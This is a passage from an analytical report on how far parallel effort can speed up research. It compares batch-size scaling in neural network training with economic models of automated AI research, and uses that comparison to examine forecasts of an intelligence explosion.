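Perchet and colleagues also prove that no plan with the same number of batches can do much better. Regret reaches the √T rate with about log log T batches, or four for a million patients. The stricter goal of doing nearly as well as possible however much the treatments differ takes about log T batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends both results to more than two options. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that going from a fixed multiple of log T batches to one batch per patient lowers regret by at most a constant factor.

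The batches have to be very unequal in size. With a million patients and three batches, the first should have only a few thousand. Five equal batches would put 200,000 patients in the first, and half of them would get the worse treatment even if a few hundred were enough to show which treatment was better. For the same reason, research teams may benefit from starting with small rounds and enlarging them later, as networks do when the batch grows during training.

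In simulations with normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, using five batches led to lower regret than UCB2, a standard method that used about 50 batches. UCB2 usually did better in the other simulations, but it can be far too slow. Perchet and colleagues calculate that a study measuring outcomes six months after treatment would take 1.5 years with their batches and 28 years with UCB2.

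The doctors need only a few rounds because they know from the start that every experiment will give a patient either treatment A or treatment B. Earlier results change how often they choose each one but never add a third treatment. If they cared only about identifying the better treatment, and not about the patients in the trial, one large batch would be enough. With the hidden directions, in contrast, the team cannot describe the useful second query until the first round is over.

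Balkanski and Singer point to a similar success in choosing a limited set of items when each new item helps less the more the set already contains, as with sensors that cover overlapping areas. The number of rounds needed for a good approximate answer fell from roughly the number of items to roughly the logarithm of that number.

Dogariu (2026), in *Sharp Lower Bounds for Parallel Log-Concave Sampling*, studies how to draw random samples from a distribution with a single smooth peak in d dimensions. When the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature stays fixed, the number of rounds needed grows only as log d. For normal distributions, the paper also works out how the number of queries needed per round depends on the number of rounds. A single round takes about d queries, and up to logarithmic factors each additional round lowers the number needed per round by a fixed percentage, until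 a small constant number is enough. With a million dimensions, a plan with half as many rounds as the slowest one needs about 1,000 queries per round. Large rounds therefore replace sequential work at a steady, predictable rate, unlike in the training curve or the breakthrough model.

### Serial work inside a round

The theorems on queries count only how often a team has to wait for answers and leave out the time spent on computation between rounds. In real research that computation takes time, and more machines cannot always shorten it. *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* counts rounds of queries separately from sequential rounds of computation.

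In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) claim that progress on many important machine learning problems, such as reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, takes more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. (The first author is not the Liu of the theorem on weakly convex functions.) They compare this to Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but extra people hardly help with a hard one because each square depends on others.

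Their definition comes from the theory of circuits. A problem is parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's size, and a number of layers no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. For an input of a million symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the circuit might have 20 layers, or 20² = 400. Every other problem is inherently serial. The definition matters only if some inherently serial problems can be solved by a single processor in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe such problems exist, but nobody has proved it.

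One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules set each cell's state in the next row from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell a million rows later seems to require working through the rows in order, because Rule 110 can simulate any computer program. Colliding billiard balls can do the same, so an exact simulation of many moving bodies is also inherently serial if the assumption holds. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that mathematical question answering is inherently serial too.

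This limits how short a research team can make each round, not how many rounds it needs. Even a laboratory that knows exactly which simulation it wants has to wait while the simulated seconds are computed in order, just as it has to wait for the steps of a training run.

Liu and colleagues note that their argument concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most practical instances. They also note that an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without tracking individual molecular collisions.

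## Shared errors, uneven timing and better methods

Even a team that averages its experiments can expect to follow the training curve only if the errors are independent, everyone waits for a common update, and the method and goal stay the same. Real laboratories break all of these conditions, which sometimes lowers the limit on useful parallel work and sometimes raises it.

### Experiments that share their errors

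Averaging can't remove an error that every experiment in a round shares, such as one from a badly calibrated thermometer. McCandlish and colleagues say their conclusions could easily be adapted to correlated examples, but they don't do the calculation. The calculation below is original to this report and uses a standard formula from survey statistics.

Suppose each experiment has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of N experiments then has an error with variance

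σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

With independent errors it would be σ²/N, so N correlated experiments are worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. Using it in place of the batch size in the training formula gives the number of rounds:

S = S_min × (1 + ρN_crit + (1 − ρ)N_crit/N)

Here N_crit is what the critical number would be if the errors were independent. Larger rounds shrink the last term but do not change ρN_crit. For ρ = 0.05 and N_crit = 1,000, ρN_crit is 50, so the project takes at least 51 times the minimum number of rounds.

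| Experiments per round | Worth in independent experiments | Rounds if errors are independent | Rounds if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 101 × S_min | 146 × S_min |
| 100 | 16.8 | 11 × S_min | 60 × S_min |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 2 × S_min | 52 × S_min |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 1.1 × S_min | 51 × S_min |

The benefit of adding experiments also levels off much earlier. The team gets within a factor of two of its new minimum number of rounds with only about 19 experiments per round, instead of 1,000. Correlation raises the minimum most when single experiments are very noisy. If N_crit were 10, the same correlation would raise it by only 50%.

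Variety among laboratories greatly reduces the loss from shared errors. If ten laboratories each run 100 experiments, and errors are correlated only within a laboratory, the 1,000 experiments give as much information as 168 independent ones. If the same correlation held across all 1,000, they would give as much as 19.6.

The formula assumes that the shared error changes randomly from round to round, as when a team tests its models on a fresh sample of questions each time. The errors then point in different directions, so the team still reaches the right answer, though slowly. A persistent error is worse because it pushes every round in the same direction. If the meters in the taxi example record every fare one euro too high, training settles on a price of 3.6 euros per kilometre instead of 3, however many trips and steps it uses. Comparing the trips wouldn't expose the error because they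 all contain it, so somebody has to check a fare with a different meter.

AI agents could share errors of this persistent kind. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. In another collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Using several of the best models may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

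Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating from other models how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway.

Agreement on wrong answers is also different from the formula's ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures ρ more directly, using three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier work, so the comparison is rough. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models like them could never raise that above 1.3.

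Shared errors do less harm to a team that can test its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, so a team with a reliable way to check answers could have found correct ones that the vote missed.

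These studies measure errors in judgement, whereas the results of experiments come from the world. A false belief shared by every agent will affect which experiments they choose and how they interpret them, but the results may still contradict it. A correlation of 0.77 between forecasts therefore doesn't estimate ρ for experiments. It is more relevant to how agents choose what to try next, because they have to choose before they have any results.

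### Starting the next experiment without waiting

Asynchronous training has no common update. Each machine computes a gradient, applies it to the shared weights immediately and starts again from the current weights. *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning* (2015) used up to 30 machines and found this about 50 per cent faster than making every machine wait for the slowest, though waiting gave the most accurate models.

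Accuracy suffers because gradients go stale. While one machine computes a gradient, others change the weights, so the gradient is for weights the model no longer has. *Making Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent Work for Transformers* (2019) explains that with N equally fast machines, each gradient arrives N − 1 updates late.

In the taxi example, a step size of 0.2 takes the price from 1 to its best value, 3, in one step. If every later gradient arrives one step late, the price goes 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and never settles. With a step size of 0.1, it overshoots to 3.5 and then settles. Stale gradients therefore require shorter steps, which cancels some of the time saved by not waiting.

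Delayed gradients harm some real networks much more than others. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2017), a network that reads handwritten digits misread 0.36 per cent of test images with fresh gradients, 0.47 per cent with an average delay of 20 steps and 0.79 per cent with 50. In the 2019 experiments, a transformer, the design behind most language models, learned nothing at its usual learning rate when the average delay was only three steps. *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning* (2018) offers a partial explanation: a delay does little harm as long as successive gradients point in similar directions.

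With a fixed step size, using too many machines can harm training. In *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024), adding machines first sped up the training of a digit-reading network, then slowed it, and eventually made it fail. On the ordinary curve, by contrast, examples beyond the critical batch size are merely wasted.

Short delays do much less harm with newer training methods. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) split language models into stages on separate machines, using a schedule that makes every gradient one step late. For a model with 360 million weights, the delay raised the final loss by 0.278 with AdamW, a common version of Adam, but by only 0.012 with Muon. More momentum consistently reduced the harm, and so did smaller batches.

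Zmushko and colleagues also tried a correction that applies the latest available update twice at each step, the second time as a stand-in for the one that hasn't arrived, and then takes back the previous stand-in. With this correction, a model with 10 billion weights reached the same final loss as one trained without delay. But *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) points out that in ordinary schedules the delay grows with the number of stages, which can reach tens or hundreds. Success with a delay of one step is therefore weak evidence that training would tolerate a delay of a hundred steps.

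A laboratory works asynchronously if it starts a new experiment whenever a machine becomes free. This can prevent a lot of idle time. If nine experiments in a round take a day and the tenth takes 30 days, waiting for the tenth leaves nine machines idle for 29 days. But with N experiments always running, the team still chooses each one without knowing the results of the N − 1 others in progress, just as it would in a round of N.

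Some experimental results stay valid when a project changes direction, while gradients go stale as the weights change. An alloy's measured melting point is still correct after a team redesigns its engine, but a finding that thicker insulation improves the engine may not be. Every gradient is like the insulation result, because it describes the slope at one set of weights. Researchers can also abandon an experiment when other results make it pointless, whereas a machine in asynchronous training finishes its gradient and applies it anyway. Delays should therefore do less harm in research than in training, at least until the team changes its whole approach.

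### Working apart and merging now and then

Separate laboratories are closer to local training, or local SGD, in which several copies of a model train independently on different data and merge only occasionally. Suppose one copy of the taxi model gets the two trips that cost 2 euros per kilometre, and a second copy gets the two that cost 4. The copies settle on prices of 2 and 4. Averaging them gives 3, the best single price for all four trips, even though the copies exchanged nothing before then.

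A widely used version for language models is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. The copies start from the same weights and each takes, for example, 30 steps. DiLoCo then averages their changes, applies the average to the shared weights with some momentum, and sends the result back to every copy. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 10 billion weights. The table gives the results for 2.4 billion weights. The batch sizes are ratios calculated from the paper's fitted formulas. The "best" batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, which is not how the critical batch size is defined.

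| Training | Best total batch size, relative to ordinary training | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2.326 |
| DiLoCo, 1 copy | 1.7 | 2.317 |
| DiLoCo, 2 copies | 2.5 | 2.323 |
| DiLoCo, 4 copies | 3.3 | 2.332 |
| DiLoCo, 8 copies | 3.5 | 2.351 |

Since the amount of data is fixed, a batch 3.5 times larger means 3.5 times fewer steps. Part of the gain comes from the extra momentum step rather than from the copies working separately, since even a single copy benefits from that step. Going from one copy to eight only doubles the best batch size and makes the model slightly worse, though this loss in quality shrinks as models grow. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that using Muon to train the copies allows larger critical batch sizes than standard DiLoCo.

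Charles and colleagues found that merging frequently mattered little. Merging after every step gave the worst results of all the intervals they tried. Beyond that, loss rose as the interval grew, but less so for larger models. If laboratories behave like these models, a field could lose little by exchanging results only every few months.

The analogy fails at the merging step, because laboratories don't average their designs. Researchers read each other's papers and adopt only what seems useful. They also specialise. DiLoCo gives both taxi copies a price of 3, with a loss of 2.5, whereas two specialised laboratories could keep their prices of 2 and 4, each for its own kind of trip, with zero loss. Researchers can also change plans as soon as they hear of something important, while DiLoCo copies receive nothing from each other between merges. But reading is slower than averaging, and a laboratory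 may never come across the result it needs.

### Better methods

In their 2019 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that preconditioning raised the critical batch size even more than momentum did. A preconditioner lengthens steps in directions where the loss curves gently and shortens them where it curves sharply.

Preconditioning in effect evens out the curvature, which lowers the minimum number of steps. But a longer step in the gentle direction also magnifies the noise there, so the full benefit requires a larger batch.

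Zhang and colleagues tested Adam and K-FAC, a method with a more elaborate preconditioner. K-FAC had the highest critical batch size on every task. Unlike momentum, both methods sometimes saved steps with small batches too.

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, explored how far the minimum number of steps could fall. They trained small language models with a nearly complete preconditioner, Gauss–Newton, which accounts for how all the weights interact. With batches so large that increasing them further saved no steps, Gauss–Newton reached the target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP, one of the strongest existing methods, took 292. Gauss–Newton also had a much higher critical batch size. However, each of its 54 steps included a series of smaller Muon steps on a simplified copy of the model, so much of the serial work remained inside those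 steps. Abreu and colleagues present Gauss–Newton as a way to find out what is possible, not as a practical method.

Muon is a compromise that needs less computation, and developers already use it. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared it with AdamW at batch sizes of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW always needed more data to reach the same loss, and its relative disadvantage did not shrink as batches grew. But *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's lead narrowed at the largest batch sizes, in a model with 320 million weights. In those experiments, more momentum lowered Muon's critical batch size, the opposite of its effect on plain gradient steps, so results for one method don't always carry over to another.

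Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five methods separately at every batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch but third at 2 million, where Shampoo, a related method, was best. The leading methods differed by at most about 0.02 in loss. The paper also proves that, on a quadratic surface with noise, plain gradient steps can do better with small batches and a full preconditioner with large ones, even if both have ideal settings. By analogy, the best way for a laboratory to run ten experiments at a time may not be the best way to run a thousand.

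In another experiment, Dang and colleagues made the batch 16 times larger partway through training, and the model fell behind one that kept its small batches. They then kept the small-batch updates in the 768 directions with the sharpest curvature, out of about 85 million, and used large batches everywhere else. This removed between 35 and 59.5 per cent of the gap over the next 8 per cent of training. Choosing 768 directions at random changed the gap by at most 3 per cent. These results suggest that a research team might similarly adjust a few very sensitive settings in small, frequent rounds while testing everything else in large ones.

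In research, a good theory can act as a preconditioner by telling the team how far to move each setting. In the earlier example with 50 settings, ten perfect rounds and exact measurements, N_crit was 51. A theory that cut the ten rounds to five without changing the minimum number of experiments would raise N_crit to 102. Better ways of dividing up research and recombining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, could also raise N_crit. A more precise instrument would lower it. When measurement noise had raised the noise scale to 101, removing that noise would return the scale to 51, and the team would need fewer experiments to make the same progress.

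Replacing the real experiment with a faster substitute shortens each round. Zhang and colleagues could test ideas on their quadratic model in seconds, while careful experiments on large networks can take weeks or months. The model correctly predicted the effects of momentum and preconditioning. Essential AI estimated that trying 64 combinations of settings on a model with 3.7 billion weights would take nearly 820,000 chip-hours. It searched on smaller models instead and used scaling rules to transfer the settings. The danger is that tests on a substitute can all share an error that more tests won't remove, such as missing a problem that appears only in large models.

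### A goal that changes

The minimum number of steps is defined only for a stated target. In training, the measure of performance stays the same throughout the run, but researchers often discover partway through a project that they have been asking the wrong question.

In the taxi example, three steps take the price from 1 to 2.75. Suppose the company then decides that it must never charge more than the real fare. The best price is now 2, which the model had reached after its first step, so the next two steps made the price worse under the new measure, although they had improved it under the old one.

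A milder form of this problem occurs in training. When a network learns to play a game, the situations it meets change as it improves, so the loss it minimises changes too. McCandlish and colleagues still found that their curve fitted most Atari games well, but the final target was a score in the same game throughout.

The effect of a changing goal on the best round size depends on what causes the change. Suppose the cause is external, such as a new law or a rival's product, and each round has a 5 per cent chance of a change that forces the team to start again. The table applies this assumption to the project with 50 settings.

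| Probes per round | Rounds with a fixed goal | Expected rounds with a changing goal | Expected experiments with a changing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 112 | 6,200 | 31,000 |
| 51 | 20 | 36 | 1,800 |
| 510 | 11 | 15 | 7,700 |

With a fixed goal, the smallest rounds needed the fewest experiments, 560 in total. They need the most when the goal can change, because the team almost never finishes before it does. Outside changes therefore favour larger rounds, although real teams can usually keep some of their earlier work and would lose less than in this example.

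Large rounds are riskier when the team's own results can change the goal. If the first results show that the question was wrong, a team that ran 510 probes has spent ten times as many on it as a team that ran 51. Small rounds make sense while the question is uncertain, and larger ones once it has settled.

In exploratory research, nobody can name the target at the start, so the number of rounds needed to reach it is known only afterwards. That number includes the rounds spent finding the right question as well as those spent answering it. Two teams of different sizes may also end up with different questions. If the larger team finishes in half as many rounds, it may have worked faster or chosen an easier question, and we can't tell which from the number of rounds alone.

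## What forecasts of automated research assume about parallel effort

To predict how fast AI will improve once AI systems do the research, a forecaster needs a rule for how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The usual rule, from growth economics, is that 1 per cent more research effort speeds up progress by the same fraction of a per cent however many researchers are already at work. The batch-size curve can give similar results for a hundredfold increase in researchers, but it gives very different ones for the much larger increases that automation could bring.

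### Stepping on toes

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard rule in 1995. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives it as

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent β stands for "fishing out", meaning ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The parallel-effort exponent λ is at most 1 and stands for "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some work and spend time coordinating, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve.

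If λ is 0.5, each hundredfold increase in the number of researchers makes progress ten times faster. A team could therefore finish a one-year project in ten minutes by becoming 2.8 billion times larger. Trammell replies to this kind of result with the example of a robot factory, whose engineers need several rounds of building and testing however many of them there are.

The lack of an upper limit mattered little while the number of researchers grew slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They estimate that once AI does all AI research, the automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does today.

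Forecasters also disagree about what L should count. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) counts the computing power spent on experiments instead of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power into a single measure of effort, so it can use the record of human research to predict what AI researchers will achieve. This prediction works only if the old exponent still holds for a far larger workforce.

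*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that λ, which measures how well research can be done in parallel, might effectively fall as the population of AI researchers grows. A fast-growing population could take on the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to divide. A calculation in the same work holds λ fixed and finds more than 300 years of technological progress in a decade.

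### Does the loop speed up?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what happens when AI systems can do all AI research but the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Eth and Davidson measure the strength of this loop with r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, which they call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

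In one illustration, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the available chips can run one researcher at first. The first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued and nothing else limited progress, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

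In this example, sixteen researchers write sixteen times as many papers as one, so λ is 1. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their projections for the first year after full automation ignore duplicated work, or "stepping on toes". If λ is constant, this omission doesn't change whether an explosion happens. Forecasters estimate r by comparing past growth in software quality with past growth in research effort. When both grow at steady rates, the ratio of the first to the second equals λ/β, so it already includes any loss from duplicated work.

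The omission does affect how fast an explosion would be. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before when λ is 1, and 79 per cent as long when λ is 0.5. Starting from a doubling time of a month, the infinite series of doublings would take 81 days with λ at 1 and 145 days with λ at 0.5.

Estimates of r are mostly above 1, but not by much. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a median of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their own best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

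*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits r into two parts. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research increases the AI labour that the same chips can supply. Capability returns measure how quickly research relaxes the limit set by tasks that only humans can do. An explosion requires both to be above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and 49 per cent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data produce an explosion. Both returns are proportional to λ, but Tadepalli notes that the data can't separate λ from the other exponents.

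Such estimates can be accurate for the past and still be wrong for a much larger workforce, because they cannot show whether λ will stay the same.

### Two curves that part after a hundredfold increase

No published source seems to compare Jones's rule with the batch-size curve, so the calculations in this and the next subsection are new. They assume that every researcher runs the same number of experiments and that rounds always take the same time. With N experiments per round, a project needs S_min × (1 + N_crit/N) rounds, so its speed is proportional to

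N / (N + N_crit)

A 1 per cent increase in N then raises the speed by about N_crit/(N + N_crit) per cent. This local exponent plays the role of λ, but it falls as N grows, from close to 1 for small teams to 0.5 at N_crit and close to 0 for very large teams.

The table starts with a team at a tenth of N_crit.

| Researchers, compared with the start | Speed on the batch-size curve | Speed with λ = 0.5 |
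|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.9 times | 31.6 times |
| 10,000 times | 11.0 times | 100 times |

An economist who measured only the hundredfold increase could not tell the two apart. One who measured only the first tenfold increase would find an exponent of 0.74 and predict from it that a thousandfold increase makes progress 166 times faster. On the batch-size curve, progress would be 10.9 times faster.

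Jones's rule may still be right for some research. In the earlier calculation, where a team keeps only its best idea and gains are heavy-tailed, λ is constant and progress has no upper limit as the team grows. With the tail exponent of 3 used there, λ is about a third. The batch-size curve fits better when researchers average their results, or when even the best possible idea can add only a limited amount in one round.

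### When acceleration would stop

Eth and Davidson's example of an explosion would be very different if the AI researchers followed the batch-size curve. Suppose N_crit is 4 and a single researcher still writes one paper a month.

| AI researchers | Papers needed to double efficiency | Months with λ = 1 | Months with N_crit = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
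| 8 | 6.75 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 10.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The loop starts with r above 1, so it speeds up at first, but it later slows down. On the batch-size curve, the local exponent is inversely proportional to N + N_crit, and r falls in proportion to the exponent. Acceleration therefore ends when N + N_crit has grown by a factor equal to the measured value of r since r was measured.

If N was much smaller than N_crit at that time, acceleration ends when N reaches (r − 1) × N_crit. For the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, that is 0.2 to 0.9 times N_crit, so acceleration ends before the workforce reaches the critical number. If N already equalled N_crit, then at Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns, a workforce only 14 per cent larger would end the acceleration.

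Technology would keep improving after that point, but its growth rate would fall. This conclusion depends heavily on N_crit staying fixed while everything else about AI research changes, but there are good reasons to expect N_crit to rise.

### Trammell's movable ceiling

Trammell adds a ceiling on effective research effort to the growth model and lets technology raise it. Effective effort equals whichever is scarcer, raw effort (researchers and chips) or parallelization technology, such as an accurate simulator of a factory or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. He thinks raw effort has usually been scarcer. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from past data.

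He describes three possible outcomes of automation. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the ceiling doesn't change the standard model's answer. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

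As an invented example, suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and each doubling of technology lets the same chips supply four times as much research effort. The ceiling is already the scarcer input unless it also grows at least fourfold with each doubling.

| Rise in the ceiling for each doubling of technology | Change in technology's growth rate |
|---|---|
| 4 times or more | +41% |
| 3 times | +22% |
| 2 times | 0% |
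| 1.5 times | −13% |

All four rows have the same λ, β and growth in raw effort. r would be 2 in every row under the standard model, so an estimate of r could not distinguish the fastest explosion from a slowdown. Trammell accepts that r is still informative in one direction, because if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there will be no explosion on fixed inputs in his model either.

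Trammell's ceiling and the training curve give similar speeds for a team of a given size. If λ is 1 for teams smaller than the ceiling, and the ceiling is at N_crit, speed rises in proportion to the number of researchers up to N_crit and then stays constant. The training curve approaches the same maximum gradually, and the two differ most at N_crit, where the training curve gives half the speed.

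Neural network training and research differ in how the limit on parallel effort changes over time. A network can't lower its own minimum number of training steps, because that takes a better training method, but a research team can improve its own methods. For example, it can build a simulator that tests twenty parts of a factory at once, then use it in every later round. Trammell points out that raising the limit is itself a research problem with the same constraints as any other, so even a large number of AI researchers could not simply remove it.

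### Better coordination and better researchers

AI researchers could start with a much higher limit than human ones on how many can usefully work together. New copies can begin with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects that switching from people to AI could therefore produce a large one-time jump in this limit.

Such a jump would matter a great deal. In the earlier comparison, a thousandfold increase in researchers made progress only 10.9 times faster. If better coordination also cut the minimum number of rounds to a tenth and left the minimum number of experiments unchanged, progress would be 100 times faster. Ten times more researchers would then raise that only to 109 times. A forecast that ignores the ceiling could therefore be about right for the first year after automation and badly wrong for the third. The jump would also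 be smaller if the copies shared errors, since correlation lowers the number of useful experiments per round.

More intelligent AI researchers may speed up research even when more copies of the same researcher would not. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is implausible, a model that treats every improvement in AI as an increase in the number of equally able researchers leaves out something important. A researcher who sees which experiment matters can reduce the number of rounds a project needs. Trammell also mentions this effect, along with the possibility that AI researchers won't leave to start rival companies, but he thinks most existing forecasts rely mainly on larger numbers of researchers.

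*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from the rest of the economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. Research spread across several sectors might reach N_crit later, since each sector has its own problems to work on, but researchers would still need some way to combine the results.

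### The slow corporations argument

Faster thinking is perhaps the strongest reason to expect fast automated research despite a limit on headcount. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make this case by comparing three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Time to work | Quality of staff |
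|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody better than NormalCorp's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Mixed |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

The hypothetical AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, for one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. If losing that much labour would slow a company down by this much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by a similar factor. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times as fast.

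The argument allows for diminishing returns from adding researchers, known as the "stepping on toes" effect. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that productivity rises with the number of employees raised to a power of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fivefold and fiftyfold increases each make the workforce a little over three times as productive. If N_crit is about 4,400, the batch-size curve gives the same gain from 800 to 4,000 employees but only a doubling from 4,000 to 200,000. With 200,000 employees, the workforce would be within about 2 per cent of its maximum speed.

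The size of the headcount gain has a limited effect on the forecast. Leaving aside quality, AutomatedCorp's labour gain is 50 for speed times 3.2 for headcount, or about 160. A guess that overall progress would be 20 times faster implies that progress grows as labour to the power 0.59. With the same exponent, a headcount gain of 2.0 would make progress 15 times faster. If AutomatedCorp had only 4,000 researchers, still working 50 times as fast, progress would be 10 times faster. The forecast therefore depends mainly on serial time, and a strict limit on headcount would reduce its estimate by half at most.

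But the argument is weaker on whether faster thinking would speed up whole rounds, because a round includes both thinking and waiting for experiments. If waiting takes 20 per cent of a round today and experiments don't get shorter, thinking 50 times faster would make the round only 4.6 times faster. Rounds could become 20 times faster only if waiting took up no more than 3 per cent of a round today.

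Greenblatt and Lifland partly deal with this by telling readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would have in long computations. In its 50 years, AutomatedCorp could spend five years on one training run with 50,000 chips. A real company would have to finish that run in a tenth of a year with 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the training can use 50 times as many chips at once. If the run is already near its critical batch size, larger batches alone can't speed it up 50-fold, because they can at most halve the number of steps.

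Fast researchers could avoid some of the waiting. With 50 times as long to think about each result, they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that algorithms will by then be efficient enough for a company to train a model roughly like GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, in a week on 100 chips. All of this would reduce the number of long experiments a project needs, so overall progress could be 20 times faster without each round of experiments being 20 times faster.

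The comparison with SlowCorp also needs some caution. A company that suddenly shrank to 800 people would be using methods designed for 4,000. A company that had always had 800 would have automated more of its work, so its disadvantage would be smaller than the thought experiment suggests. On the batch-size curve, cutting staff by a given factor also always changes the speed more than increasing staff by the same factor. At N_crit, a fivefold cut reduces the speed to a third, but a fivefold increase multiplies it by only 1.7.

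Greenblatt and Lifland reply to this kind of objection with a story about aliens who have as many chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly. To them, a company like NormalCorp would look as extreme as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they might wrongly conclude that the extra labour would be useless. Without evidence about how close today's laboratories are to a limit, we could be making the same mistake. The story is a fair reason to doubt confident claims that returns are about to collapse, but it is not evidence that N_crit is far away.

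### How short a loop can get

Forethought's 2026 paper adds a limit that would apply even if there were no limit on parallel work. It defines generation time as the time one feedback loop takes, from when an AI system starts developing an improvement to when the improved system starts work. Standard models treat this process as continuous, but it happens in steps because the next loop can't use an improvement until it is ready.

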